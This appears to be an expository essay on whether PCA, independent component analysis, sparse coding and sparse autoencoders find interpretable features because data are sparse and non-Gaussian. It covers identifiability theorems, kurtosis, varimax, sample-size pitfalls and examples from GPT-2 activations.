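# Do unsupervised methods find interpretable features because the data are sparse and non-Gaussian?

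## What makes a feature interpretable, and the possible explanations

Unsupervised feature discovery is the search for structure in unlabelled data. A researcher gives an algorithm a large table of numbers, such as the pixels of photographs or the internal states of a neural network, and the algorithm returns a list of directions. Each direction is a weighted sum of the table's columns, which gives every example a score. The algorithm isn't told what the numbers represent, yet people who look at the highest-scoring examples can often say what those examples have in common.

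Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, describe a typical case. They ran GPT-2 Small, a language model OpenAI released in 2019, over text from a public corpus and recorded a million activations at each layer. An activation is the list of 768 numbers that the model computes at one token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They then applied independent component analysis, a method engineers first developed to separate mixed signals, to the activations. The score along one of the resulting directions, number 67 in layer 6, stays close to zero throughout a sentence about going to a library to study. In a sentence about a woman who stops at a bank, the score rises at *bank* and stays up around *deposit*, *check*, *withdraw* and *cash*. A human reader labelled the direction "financial" only after the fitting, which used no list of topics or human judgement about money.

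Layer 6 has infinitely many directions, and most of them presumably score text in ways nobody could describe. So it is odd that a purely numerical procedure finds one about money.

A *feature* is a direction in the data, or in a network's activations, together with each example's score on it. A feature is *interpretable* if a person or a language model can state what makes it active, and that statement predicts when it will be active on new examples. The definition requires prediction because people can find something in common among almost any handful of examples.

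### What the methods optimise

Principal component analysis (PCA), the oldest of the methods relevant here, gives a data vector $x$ with the mean subtracted a score $y = w \cdot x$ along a direction $w$ of length one. PCA first picks the direction whose scores have the largest variance. It then repeatedly picks the direction with the largest variance among those whose scores are uncorrelated with the scores on the directions already chosen. PCA uses only means and covariances, so it ranks two directions equally if their scores have the same variance, even if the scores on one form two separate clumps and the scores on the other form a bell curve.

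Dividing each principal component by its standard deviation produces *whitened* data, in which every direction has variance one and any two perpendicular directions are uncorrelated. Whitened data remain white under any rotation, so the means and covariances do not determine any of the rotation's free angles. In 768 dimensions, there are 768 × 767 / 2 = 294,528 such angles.

Independent component analysis (ICA) chooses that rotation. Hyvärinen and Oja (2000), in *Independent Component Analysis*, introduce it with two people talking in a room that contains two microphones. Each microphone records a weighted sum of the two voices, which gives the model

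$$x = As,$$

where $s$ holds the *sources*, the hidden variables that produced the data, and $A$ is an unknown matrix of mixing weights. The task is to recover $s$ from $x$ alone, on the assumption that the sources are independent, so that the value of one carries no information about the value of another. Sums of independent variables tend towards the Gaussian, the familiar bell curve. ICA therefore goes in the opposite direction and looks for the rotation whose coordinates are as far from Gaussian as possible, which under certain conditions provably recovers the sources. A common yardstick for the distance is

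$$J(y) \propto \big(E[G(y)] - E[G(\nu)]\big)^2,$$

where $E$ is the average, $\nu$ is a standard Gaussian variable and $G$ is a function such as $\log\cosh$, which grows slowly enough that a few extreme values do not dominate the result. Standard ICA returns at most as many components as the data have dimensions.

Sparse coding lifts that limit. It describes each example as a sum of a few entries from a *dictionary* $D$, which may be overcomplete, that is, have more entries than the data have dimensions. The usual objective is to minimise, over all examples,

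$$\lVert x - Dz \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|.$$

The first term is the error in rebuilding $x$ from the code $z$. The second adds a cost for every bit of activity in the code, and $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between the two. (The dictionary entries must have a fixed length, or the procedure could cut the cost for free by stretching $D$ and shrinking $z$.)

Solving this problem separately for every example is slow, so a sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a small neural network instead. *Navigating the Concept Space of Language Models* (2026) describes an encoder that turns an activation into a much longer code and a decoder that turns the code back into an approximate activation. Training reduces the error in this approximation, while a constraint keeps all but a few entries of the code inactive. The model under study stays frozen. The dictionaries can be very large. Bricken, Templeton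 and colleagues, writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread in 2023, trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries on a layer of 512 neurons.

None of these objectives includes a term for meaning. They contain variances, averages of $G$, reconstruction errors and sizes of codes, all of which one can compute from the table of numbers alone. If someone kept Liu and Han's activations but replaced the text behind each of them with gibberish, all four procedures would return the same features, and only a person reading the top examples would notice the change.

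### Sparse, non-Gaussian and heavy-tailed

People often use "sparse" and "non-Gaussian" as if they were the same property. A variable is *sparse* if it is inactive or near zero on most examples. It is *non-Gaussian* if it has any distribution other than the normal one, which is a much weaker condition. The statistic that most often stands in for both is *excess kurtosis*,

$$\kappa = \frac{E[(y-\mu)^4]}{\sigma^4} - 3,$$

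with $\mu$ the mean and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. The fourth power makes values far from the mean count for a great deal and values near it for almost nothing, so $\kappa$ measures how far and how often a variable strays into its tails. Subtracting 3 puts the Gaussian at zero.

For an on/off variable that is active on a fraction $p$ of examples, the formula reduces to $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$, which makes comparison easy.

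| Variable | Excess kurtosis | Mostly at or near zero? | Gaussian? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | −2 | no | no |
| On/off, active on 30% of examples | −1.2 | yes | no |
| Uniform | −1.2 | no | no |
| Gaussian | 0 | no | yes |
| On/off, active on about 21% | 0 | yes | no |
| Laplace (sharp peak, long tails) | 3 | loosely | no |
| On/off, active on 10% | 5.1 | yes | no |
| On/off, active on 1% | 95 | yes | no |

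The uniform variable is non-Gaussian without being sparse in any sense. Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate ICA with two uniform sources, and a sparsity penalty would give such sources no advantage. Kurtosis is also an imperfect measure of sparsity, as the on/off variables show. A variable that is on 30% of the time has negative excess kurtosis, and one that is on about 21% of the time has zero excess kurtosis, even though its distribution looks nothing like a bell curve. Kurtosis climbs steeply only when activity becomes rare. For example, a detector for a word that appears once in 300 tokens would have an excess kurtosis near 295. A single outlier can also produce a high value, and Hyvärinen and Oja warn against relying on kurtosis for this reason.

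### How people judge whether a feature is interpretable

The quickest way to check whether a feature is interpretable is to read the examples that score highest on it. Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira (2023), in *Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA*, applied ICA to word embeddings, the vectors a model learns for single words, and named each axis after its highest-scoring word. *Dishes*, *meat* and *noodles* score high on one axis, and *cars* and *ferrari* on another. The word *ferrari* also scores high on an axis for Italian things.

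Top examples come only from the extreme end of the distribution, and several labels may fit them equally well. Liu and Han therefore had annotators look at middling, near-zero and opposite-sign examples when the pattern was unclear, and then write test sentences. They guessed that one component tracked the language of video games and tested it on advice about holding off a fight until a teammate is ready, which scored 21.5. A sentence with the same structure about waiting before dinner scored 0.2. A label that passes such a test has correctly predicted scores on new sentences, although the person who thought of the label also chose those sentences.

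The word-intruder test depends less on the annotator's imagination. *Exploring Interpretability of Independent Components of Word Embeddings* (Musil and Mareček, 2022) uses a version in which human annotators see the four most extreme words of one component and a word from near the top of another, randomly chosen component, and have to pick the word that does not belong. Guessing succeeds 20% of the time. Being able to find some pattern in any five words doesn't help, because only one word is the correct answer. However, the test shows only that a set of words is related, not what makes the feature active.

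Researchers use language models to interpret dictionaries with thousands of entries. One model reads passages where a feature is active and writes an explanation. A model then predicts from the explanation alone where the feature will be active, and the *auto-interpretability score* measures how well those predictions match the feature's actual activity. The Alignment Forum post *autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* describes a feature that was active on the pound, euro and dollar signs in a list of prices but not on the digits. Its explanation was too narrow, and would apparently have scored better if it had covered other currency symbols. The score therefore depends on the model that writes the explanation as well as on the feature. It can also favour simple features, because "active on the word *after*" is easier to write and apply than a description of a turn in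 an argument.

### Four explanations

The statistical explanation is that interpretable features result from the distribution of the data. Most topics, objects and words are absent from most examples, and many occur largely independently of one another. Directions that correspond to them should then have sparse or otherwise non-Gaussian scores, and a method that seeks such scores will find them. If this is right, the interpretable features should change or vanish when the same method is applied to inputs with a different distribution. The method should also find a meaningless variable planted in the data, provided that the variable has the right distribution. *Feature learning from non-Gaussian inputs* (Ricci, Bardone and Goldt, 2025) begins with an observation that gives this explanation some support, which is that the first-layer filters of deep image networks resemble those that ICA learns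 from natural images. Because the two procedures have little in common, the resemblance suggests that the filters depend a good deal on the images.

But the design of a method also affects which features it returns. A sparsity penalty produces rarely active features from almost any input, including noise, and a large dictionary has room for narrow features that a small one would have to merge. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Directions in Language Models* argues that ICA cannot learn an overcomplete basis "and so has no way of learning rare features". That seems too strong, since rare features have high kurtosis and ICA tends to favour them, though it can return only a limited number of features. If design is the main reason features are interpretable, then changing the dictionary size, the penalty or the preprocessing on the same data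 should change interpretability a great deal, and sparse-looking features should also appear where the data contain nothing sparse.

For language models, another possible explanation is that training has already arranged the activations along meaningful directions, and the unsupervised method only recovers them. GPT-2's input vector for *bank* is the same in every sentence, so the trained network must have computed anything in layer 6 that separates a bank with a cashier from the bank of a river. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Huben, Cunningham and colleagues, 2024) starts from a hypothesis of this kind, called *superposition*: a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction in activation space. The explanation predicts that a network with random weights, fed the same text, should yield far fewer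 interpretable features. It doesn't apply to ICA or sparse coding run directly on pixels, because no trained network is involved.

Finally, the pattern may partly reflect how easily readers find explanations. People are good at finding a common thread in a small set of examples, and language models that write explanations are at least as fluent. In that case, readers should label arbitrary directions that are active on few examples almost as readily as learned ones, and the labels should predict new cases poorly. Liu and Han found that an SAE feature publicly labelled "positive affirmations and encouragement" was much more active in their test sentences for a woman with stereotypically feminine interests than for a man with stereotypically masculine ones. The label was plausible but probably wrong, or at least incomplete. They also found that components with higher kurtosis tended to depend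 on less context. A feature that depends on a word or two is easy to explain from its top examples, so a correlation between kurtosis and interpretability scores could reflect how easy narrow features are to describe, rather than a special tie between non-Gaussian directions and concepts.

The four explanations can all be true at once. For example, most text doesn't mention money, and mentions of it cluster where they occur. GPT-2 has learned to carry that context forward from word to word, ICA's limited number of components may favour one broad financial direction over many narrow ones, and a reader chose the label "financial" when "errands in town" would also have fitted the sentence about the bank. The dispute is over how much each explanation contributes, and some findings cannot settle it. Yamagiwa and colleagues matched ICA axes across word embeddings from seven languages. Speakers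 of all seven write about ships and meals, which fits the statistical explanation, but the embeddings were also trained in similar ways, which could also explain the match.

### Selection by statistics and selection by meaning

*Selection by statistics* means that a method returns a feature because its distribution has the shape the method is designed to find, regardless of the feature's meaning. *Selection by meaning* means that a method returns a feature, or favours it over others with the same distribution, because it corresponds to a concept.

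Suppose two directions in layer 6 have identical histograms of scores, but one scores high on words about money and the other on an arbitrary scatter of tokens. ICA's measure $J$ has the same value for both, so it gives no reason to prefer the financial one. An SAE's loss is harder to compare because it depends on how all the features together reconstruct each activation, which a single histogram does not determine. That loss is still a function of only the activations, so neither formula directly favors meaning.

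An unsupervised method could still favour concepts indirectly, even though no term in its objective refers to them. People choose the corpus, adjust the sparsity penalty until the features are easy to interpret, and publish and reuse the designs that produce such features. After enough rounds, these choices could lead to a method that favours concepts, which would be a form of the design explanation. The network's training could also contribute, since a network that has to predict text predicts better if it represents whatever matters for prediction. The unsupervised method would then still select features by their statistics, but what the network had learned would have shaped those statistics.

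The statistical explanation depends on a link between whether a direction is interpretable and how its values are distributed. Liu and Han state the intuition that many interpretable directions are selective, and that selective directions should look less Gaussian than random ones. A similar, older argument comes from projection pursuit, a technique for finding informative views of high-dimensional data. As Hyvärinen and Oja report it, the Gaussian is the least interesting distribution, and the most interesting directions are the least Gaussian. "Interesting" there means having some structure, such as clusters, and a cluster need not correspond to anything that a person has a word for.

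Interpretable variables don't always have non-Gaussian distributions. The heights of adult men, for example, are easy to interpret but close to normally distributed, so a search for non-Gaussian directions would not single them out. A variable can also have an unusual distribution without being meaningful. Liu and Han rescale every activation to the same length before fitting, partly because a few tokens produce enormous values that would otherwise distort the fit. Musil and Mareček point out that ICA returns as many components as the user asks for, some of which may contain only noise. The statistical explanation can allow for both kinds of exception, but it requires interpretable features to be clearly more common among the most non-Gaussian directions than among directions drawn at random.

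## Why non-Gaussian sources can be recovered and Gaussian ones cannot

The statistical explanation depends on a mathematical result about ICA. If the data are linear mixtures of independent, non-Gaussian sources, the distribution of the data determines those sources, apart from trivial choices such as their order. A search for non-Gaussian directions can then find them. If the sources were Gaussian, infinitely many sets of sources would fit the same distribution, and more data would not help to choose between them.

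### Whitening leaves only a rotation

In the model $x = As$, $x$ holds $n$ measurements with mean zero, $s$ holds $n$ independent sources, and $A$ is an invertible $n \times n$ matrix. Doubling a source and halving its column of $A$ leaves $x$ unchanged, as does flipping the signs of both or reordering the sources along with their columns. Hyvärinen and Oja therefore set the variance of every source to one by convention, and accept that the signs and order of the sources remain arbitrary.

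With unit variances, the covariance matrix of the data is $E[xx^\top] = A\,E[ss^\top]A^\top = AA^\top$. Let $U$ hold the eigenvectors of this matrix and the diagonal matrix $\Lambda$ its eigenvalues. The whitened data are

$$\tilde x = U\Lambda^{-1/2}U^\top x = \tilde A s.$$

The whitened data have identity covariance, so the new mixing matrix satisfies $\tilde A \tilde A^\top = I$. It must therefore be a rotation, possibly combined with a reflection. This reduces the problem from finding the $n^2$ entries of $A$ to finding the rotation's angles.

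Hyvärinen and Oja illustrate the steps with two uniform sources, whose scatter plot fills a square. Mixing them with the matrix $\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&1\end{pmatrix}$ turns the square into a parallelogram, and whitening turns the parallelogram into a tilted square. Only the angle of the tilt remains unknown. Means and covariances don't determine this angle, but it is visible from the edges of the square.

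### What goes wrong with Gaussian sources

A plot of two independent Gaussian sources has no edges or corners. Their joint density is

$$p(s_1,s_2) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\exp\!\left(-\frac{s_1^2+s_2^2}{2}\right),$$

which depends only on the distance from the origin. The cloud is round, and it stays round after any rotation. If $Q$ is a rotation, the entries of $Qs$ are again independent Gaussians with variance one, and

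$$As = (AQ^\top)(Qs).$$

The matrix $A$ with sources $s$ and the matrix $AQ^\top$ with sources $Qs$ therefore produce the same data. Forré (2026), in *Foundations of Independent Component Analysis*, points out that for Gaussian sources this ambiguity covers every rotation, whereas for non-Gaussian sources only the order, sign and scale remain undetermined.

Rotating independent non-Gaussian sources makes them dependent. Take two fair coins, each scored $+1$ or $-1$, and rotate them by 45 degrees to get $y_1 = (s_1+s_2)/\sqrt2$ and $y_2 = (s_1-s_2)/\sqrt2$. The rotated scores are uncorrelated, so they are a valid PCA solution. But when the coins agree, $y_1$ is $\pm\sqrt2$ and $y_2$ is zero, and the reverse holds when they disagree, so $y_1$ determines whether $y_2$ is zero. Only rotations that return the original coins remove this dependence.

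The Darmois–Skitovich theorem extends the observation to any number of sources. Take two weighted sums of the same independent variables, $\sum_j a_j s_j$ and $\sum_j b_j s_j$. If the two sums are independent of each other, then every variable that has a non-zero weight in both is Gaussian. The proof uses the logarithm of each variable's characteristic function, $\log E[e^{its_j}]$, which simply adds up when one sums independent variables. Independence of the two sums forces these logarithms to be polynomials for the shared variables, and a theorem of Marcinkiewicz leaves the Gaussian as the only non-constant variable for which that is possible. (If two variables have weights in the same proportion, the argument applies only to their combination. Cramér's theorem then completes it, because a sum of independent variables is exactly Gaussian only if each of them is.)

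Comon (1994), in *Independent Component Analysis, a new concept?*, presented ICA as an extension of PCA, which can impose independence only up to the second order, by removing correlations. His theorem applies to independent, non-constant sources, at most one of which is Gaussian. If a rotation of these sources gives independent outputs, the outputs are the sources themselves, up to order and sign.

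The theorem follows from Darmois–Skitovich in a few lines. Let $y = Cs$ be the outputs, with $C$ orthogonal, and suppose they are independent. Any source with a non-zero weight in two outputs must be Gaussian, and at most one source is Gaussian, so two outputs share at most one source. The corresponding rows of $C$ are perpendicular, so the products of their weights sum to zero over all sources. At most one of these products can be non-zero, so they must all be zero. No two outputs therefore share a source, and each output is a single source with its sign kept or flipped. A single Gaussian source can still be recovered because a rotation must mix at least two directions. Once the other $n-1$ directions are known, the last one must be perpendicular to all of them.

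Engineers had working algorithms before they had this explanation. Pavan and Miranda (2018), in *On the Darmois-Skitovich Theorem and Spatial Independence in Blind Source Separation*, recount that Ans, Hérault and Jutten showed in 1985 that mixed signals could be separated, before anyone knew why the techniques worked or where they would fail. The theorem Comon needed was already in the statistical literature on factor analysis, where Darmois and Skitovich had independently published it in 1953.

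Even when several sources are Gaussian, the data determine the columns of the mixing matrix that belong to non-Gaussian sources, up to scale and order. This follows from a more general theorem, due to Kagan, Linnik and Rao and given by Forré, under which two mixing matrices for the same data can differ only in the columns that belong to Gaussian sources. According to *Identifiability of overcomplete independent component analysis* (2024), if no source is Gaussian, the data determine $A$ if and only if no two of its columns are parallel, even when there are more sources than measurements. That result matters for large dictionaries, although with more sources than measurements, simply inverting $A$ no longer gives the source values.

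All of this assumes linear mixing and fully independent sources. *Beyond independent component analysis* (2025) reports that if the sources meet only a weaker condition, pairwise mean independence, non-Gaussianity is not enough to recover them.

### How a search finds the sources

Comon's theorem identifies the right answer but doesn't give a quick way to find it. The usual shortcut relies on the central limit theorem, by which sums of independent variables tend towards a Gaussian. Any direction $w$ in the whitened data gives a score $y = w\cdot \tilde x = \sum_j z_j s_j$, where $z_j$ is the weight that the direction places on source $j$. If several weights are non-zero, $y$ is a sum of independent variables and is usually closer to Gaussian than the sources are. The score should be least Gaussian when only one weight is non-zero. Pavan and Miranda point out that, by Cramér's theorem, a finite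 mixture of non-Gaussian sources approaches a Gaussian but never reaches it.

For kurtosis, the argument can be made exact. If the sources have variance one and $w$ has length one, then

$$\kappa(y) = \sum_j z_j^4\,\kappa(s_j), \qquad \sum_j z_j^2 = 1.$$

The fourth powers of the weights add up to one if a single weight is $\pm1$ and the others are zero, and to less than one otherwise. So the absolute kurtosis of a mixture cannot exceed the largest absolute kurtosis among its sources. Forré shows that it reaches this maximum only when the direction matches a single source with that absolute kurtosis.

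Hyvärinen and Oja link non-Gaussianity to independence through negentropy, a measure of non-Gaussianity equal to how much lower a variable's entropy is than that of a Gaussian with the same variance. When outputs are uncorrelated and have variance one, their total dependence is a constant minus the sum of their negentropies. The rotation that makes the outputs most independent therefore also maximizes their total non-Gaussianity.

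FastICA, the algorithm they recommend, improves one direction at a time. It begins with a random $w$ of length one and replaces it by

$$w \leftarrow E\big[\tilde x\, g(w\cdot \tilde x)\big] - E\big[g'(w\cdot \tilde x)\big]\,w,$$

then rescales the result to length one and repeats until the direction stops changing. Here $g$ is the derivative of the function $G$ that measures non-Gaussianity, so $G = \log\cosh$ gives $g = \tanh$. The rule is an approximation to Newton's method, and it is cheap because white data make the matrix that Newton's method would have to invert nearly a multiple of the identity.

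One update is easy to follow if $G$ is the fourth power, which amounts to using kurtosis. Up to a constant factor, $g(u) = u^3$, and for independent sources the averages reduce to

$$z_j \leftarrow \kappa(s_j)\,z_j^3,$$

followed by rescaling. Suppose there are two sources with the same kurtosis and the initial weights are 0.8 and 0.6, which is 37 degrees away from the first source. Cubing gives 0.512 and 0.216, and rescaling gives 0.92 and 0.39. The angle has dropped to 23 degrees. It is about 4 degrees after the second update and 0.02 degrees after the third. To find further sources, the algorithm keeps each new direction perpendicular to the ones it already has.

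The factor $\kappa(s_j)$ in the update favours sources with high kurtosis. Suppose one source is a concept present in 1% of examples and the other is present in 10%. The kurtosis version then converges on the rarer one unless the starting direction is within about 13 degrees of the more common one. This matters mainly if someone stops after the first few components instead of extracting them all. The $\log\cosh$ version gives extreme values less weight, so its preference for rare concepts should be weaker.

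### Rare and common concepts

The excess kurtosis of an on/off concept, $1/(p(1-p)) - 6$, depends only on the fraction $p$ of examples that contain it. The formula with fourth powers gives the effect of mixing. An equal mixture of two independent concepts, at 45 degrees to each, has weights of $1/\sqrt2$. Their fourth powers are $1/4$ each and sum to $1/2$, so the mixture has half the excess kurtosis. With 100 equal weights of $1/10$, the fourth powers sum to $100/10{,}000$, which leaves one hundredth. Skewness, the average cube of the standardised score, measures how lopsided a distribution is. It follows the same rule with third powers, so it falls more slowly.

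| Concept present in | Kurtosis alone | Two mixed | 100 mixed | Skewness alone | Two mixed | 100 mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of examples | 95 | 47.5 | 0.95 | 9.8 | 7.0 | 0.98 |
| 10% | 5.1 | 2.6 | 0.05 | 2.7 | 1.9 | 0.27 |
| about 21% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 0.14 |
| 50% | −2 | −1 | −0.02 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Rare concepts are thus much easier to tell apart from mixtures, at least with plenty of data. If 768 independent concepts, each present in 1% of examples, are mixed into a space of 768 dimensions, the direction of a single concept has a kurtosis of 95. A randomly chosen direction has an expected kurtosis of about 0.37, because the fourth powers of its weights add up to only 3/770 on average. If real activations were similar, the most non-Gaussian directions would be single concepts and randomly chosen directions would look almost Gaussian.

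Rarity also makes kurtosis harder to estimate. In a sample of 10,000 examples, a concept with $p = 0.01$ appears about 100 times, and those 100 examples supply nearly all of its kurtosis. A concept with $p = 0.0001$ appears about once, and a single recording error could produce the same kurtosis.

At the other end, a concept present in half of all examples has a kurtosis of −2. Forré proves that this is the lowest possible value and that only a variable with two equally likely values reaches it. Such a concept is clearly non-Gaussian by absolute kurtosis, but a method that searches for sparse scores can miss it. Suppose half of a corpus is English and half French, and half of the texts in each language are formal. Language and formality then behave like the two coins. Rotating them by 45 degrees gives one direction that separates formal English from informal French and is zero for all other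 texts, and another that separates informal English from formal French. Each rotated score is zero on half of the texts, and its average absolute value is 0.71, compared with 1 for language or formality. A method that rotates whitened data to minimize this average would therefore favor the two combinations over language and formality. ICA based on absolute kurtosis would select language and formality, because their absolute kurtosis is 2 and that of the combinations is 1.

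At $p \approx 0.21$, kurtosis is zero for the concept and for every mixture of such concepts, so a search based on kurtosis alone has nothing to go on. The distribution is still lopsided, with a skewness of about 1.4 that drops to 1 in an equal mixture of two, so a search for high skewness can find the concept. A classical approximation to negentropy that Hyvärinen and Oja quote uses both statistics:

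$$J(y) \approx \tfrac{1}{12}E[y^3]^2 + \tfrac{1}{48}\kappa(y)^2.$$

It gives 0.17 for the concept at 21%, where the kurtosis term is zero, and 0.08 for the concept at 50%, where the skewness term is zero.

Both terms can be zero at once. Forré's example is a variable that takes a positive value on one sixth of examples, the opposite value on another sixth, and zero on the rest, as an opinion might if most texts did not express it. The average of $\log\cosh$ for this variable is about 0.357, compared with 0.375 for a Gaussian, a small but nonzero difference. Forré uses the example to explain why the theorems assume only that the sources are non-Gaussian. A source with zero kurtosis can still be recovered using a different measure.

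### Simple structure and varimax

Psychologists faced the same rotation problem decades before ICA. In factor analysis, a researcher tries to explain many test scores by a few hidden factors. In *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, Rohe and Zeng (2020) give the example of a long exam. Two dimensions may summarise the students' answers well, and after a suitable rotation an analyst may recognise one as linguistic ability and the other as mathematical ability. The rotation doesn't change how well the two dimensions fit the answers.

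Louis Thurstone, who developed much of the method in the 1930s and 1940s, proposed choosing the rotation with *simple structure*, in which most entries of the rotated factor matrix are zero. By his own account, the proposal met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". He checked for simple structure by plotting the factors in pairs. In a convincing plot, most points lay near the origin or along two "radial streaks". If the points filled a circle evenly, he warned, no placement of the axes would be convincing.

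Anderson and Rubin showed in 1956 that under a model with Gaussian factors, all rotations fit equally well. This seems to make the choice of rotation arbitrary and any interpretation of the result unfounded. Textbooks have repeated this objection ever since, and Rohe and Zeng quote several that also say rotation makes factors easier to interpret, usually on the grounds that sparse factors are simpler.

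The most popular rotation is varimax, which Henry Kaiser published in 1958. If $y_{i\ell}$ is the score of example $i$ on rotated factor $\ell$, varimax maximises

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{i\ell}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n} y_{i\ell}^2\Big)^2\right],$$

the variance of the squared scores, added over the $k$ factors. When the scores come from PCA and all have the same variance, the second term is the same for every rotation. Varimax then maximises the sum of the fourth powers, which for centred scores means the total kurtosis. It is in effect an ICA method that looks for positive kurtosis.

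Rohe and Zeng answer the old objection with a result James Clerk Maxwell published in 1860, that among distributions of independent variables, only the Gaussian is unchanged by every rotation. Anderson and Rubin's conclusion therefore applies only to Gaussian factors. Rohe and Zeng then prove that PCA followed by varimax recovers the true factors, up to order and sign, if the factors are independent and *leptokurtic* (have positive excess kurtosis). The proof covers large, noisy tables in which most entries are zero, provided that the numbers of rows and columns grow together and extreme values are not too common. Convergence may be slow, because the bound on the error shrinks roughly as the inverse fourth root of the amount of data per row, ignoring a logarithmic factor.

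Rohe and Zeng connect this condition to Thurstone's plots with a second theorem. Any variable that is exactly zero on more than five sixths of examples, without being constant, has positive excess kurtosis if its fourth moment is finite. So when Thurstone looked for sparse factors, he was unknowingly checking a condition under which varimax works. The on/off concepts in the table above fit the same pattern. For a social network with overlapping groups, Rohe and Zeng find that varimax needs each group to contain less than about 21% or more than about 79% of the people. They call this condition "awkward" and note that another rotation from the ICA literature would remove it.

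The proof makes the statistical explanation more credible because it explains why varimax succeeds without relying on readers finding sparse factors easier to describe. It doesn't show that the factors psychologists reported over the decades were real, since that would require the factors to be independent, and Thurstone's plots can test independence only for pairs. It also doesn't rule out the textbook explanation, because a sparse factor could be both correctly estimated and easier to read. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) derives conditions under which varimax succeeds or fails in the harder case where kurtosis approaches zero or the number of factors grows.

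Rohe and Zeng also apply the method to 300,000 *New York Times* articles, using a table of which of 102,660 words each article contains. They computed 50 principal components, discarded 12 that a few articles dominated, and kept the first eight of the rest. Pairwise plots of these components show streaks at odd angles to the axes. After varimax, the streaks lie along the axes. The plots are good evidence that the rotation is not arbitrary for these data, but someone has to read the articles at the far end of an axis to learn whether it corresponds to a topic.

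### Recovered sources need not be meaningful

Comon's theorem and Rohe and Zeng's both guarantee the recovery of sources, and neither requires the sources to be meaningful. Suppose someone added a fixed vector to 1% of a model's activations, chosen by a random number generator. Whether an activation was chosen would be a source with a kurtosis of 95, the same as a word that occurs in 1% of examples, and ICA could recover it in the same way. Conversely, no search based on the distribution could separate two independent Gaussian traits, however easy they were to interpret.

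Hyvärinen and Oja describe a brain-recording experiment by Vigário and colleagues that illustrates what counts as a source in practice. The experimenters measured magnetic fields around a person's head with 122 sensors in a helmet. They asked the person to blink, move their eyes sideways and bite, and they put a digital watch one metre from the helmet. ICA separated components for the biting muscles, the eye movements, the blinks, the heartbeat and the watch. The experimenters could recognise most of these disturbances in the output because they had arranged them themselves. Another component came from a sensor that was noisier than the rest, which counts as a source just as the heartbeat does.

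Hyvärinen and Oja also describe a study in which Kiviluoto and Oja applied ICA to the weekly cash flow of 40 shops in one retail chain over 140 weeks, after reducing the data to five dimensions. Two of the five components jump at holidays, most visibly at Christmas, one follows the seasons, and one resembles a slow trend. Hyvärinen and Oja suggest that the fifth may reflect the chain's position relative to its competitors, but note that other interpretations are possible. ICA produced all five components in the same way, but the holiday components were easier to name because their peaks could be checked against a calendar.

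## Where the mathematical guarantee stops

Comon's theorem applies when the exact distribution of the data is known, the sources are independent, and there are no more sources than dimensions. Photographs and language-model activations probably meet none of these conditions exactly. ICA still returns directions when the conditions fail, and some of those directions can be strongly non-Gaussian without matching any source.

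### Too few examples

High-dimensional data look Gaussian when projected onto most directions, almost regardless of what the data contain. Diaconis and Freedman (1984) proved this in *Asymptotics of Graphical Projection Pursuit*, under two conditions that Meckes (2009) restates in *Quantitative asymptotics of graphical projection pursuit*. The data vectors must have nearly equal lengths, and most pairs of them must be nearly perpendicular. The corners of a high-dimensional cube centred at the origin meet both conditions, even though each coordinate takes only two values. A random direction mixes many of these coordinates, which brings the projected values close to a bell curve.

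Meckes also gives a lower bound on how many random directions someone would have to try to find one that is non-Gaussian by a given amount. The bound grows exponentially with the number of dimensions, but its constants are too small to guarantee anything at 768 dimensions, so it is better read as a trend. Chance would therefore be a poor explanation if a direction chosen in advance had scores far from Gaussian.

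But ICA searches for the least Gaussian direction instead of choosing one in advance, and a search can find patterns in a sample that the underlying distribution lacks. Suppose there are 500 examples in 768 dimensions. Choosing a score for each example imposes only 500 linear equations on a direction's 768 weights. Unless the examples are linearly dependent, for any list of scores there is a direction that produces it, up to scale. The list could be 1 for every tenth example and 0 for the rest. *Kurtosis-based projection pursuit for matrix-valued data* (2021) cites a similar result by Pires and Branco that for any chosen arrangement of points in a two-dimensional plot, some view of the data shows it if the number of dimensions is at least the number of examples minus one.

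In *Projection pursuit in high dimensions*, Bickel, Kur and Nadler (2018) studied pure Gaussian noise with $p$ dimensions and $n$ examples as both numbers grow. If $p/n$ tends to infinity, any distribution can be approximated by some projection of the noise. If $p/n$ tends to a positive constant, projections can approximate some non-Gaussian distributions but not others. All projections become Gaussian only if $p/n$ tends to zero. Bickel and colleagues name ICA among the methods these results limit.

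Liu and Han's million activations amount to about 1,300 per dimension, which should be enough to estimate the overall shape of a distribution, but kurtosis is more sensitive to outliers. In whitened Gaussian noise with $d$ dimensions, a direction pointing straight at one example gives that example a score of about $\sqrt d$, the length of a typical whitened vector, while the other scores look like ordinary noise. Averaged over $n$ examples, the fourth power of that one score produces an excess kurtosis of about $d^2/n$. In 768 dimensions, this is 59 for 10,000 examples, 5.9 for 100,000 and 0.6 for a million. At 100,000 examples, noise alone contains directions with a higher excess kurtosis than the 5.1 of a perfectly recovered concept present in 10% of examples.

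Searching over directions can find a kurtosis of 0.6, whereas the sampling error for a direction fixed in advance is only about $\sqrt{24/n}$, or 0.005 for a million examples. The false component almost disappears if the search uses $\log\cosh$ instead of kurtosis, because an example that scores 27.7 then contributes about 27 to the sum rather than 590,000.

Särelä and Vigário (2003), in *Overlearning in Marginal Distribution-Based ICA*, warn that ICA can produce false components of this kind, which look like isolated spikes, when there are few samples or considerable noise. They argue that a more severe problem, which ICA cannot solve within its own model, arises when slow fluctuations dominate the data, with power falling off with frequency as $1/f$. Neighbouring tokens in a text also resemble each other, so a million tokens carry less information than a million independent examples.

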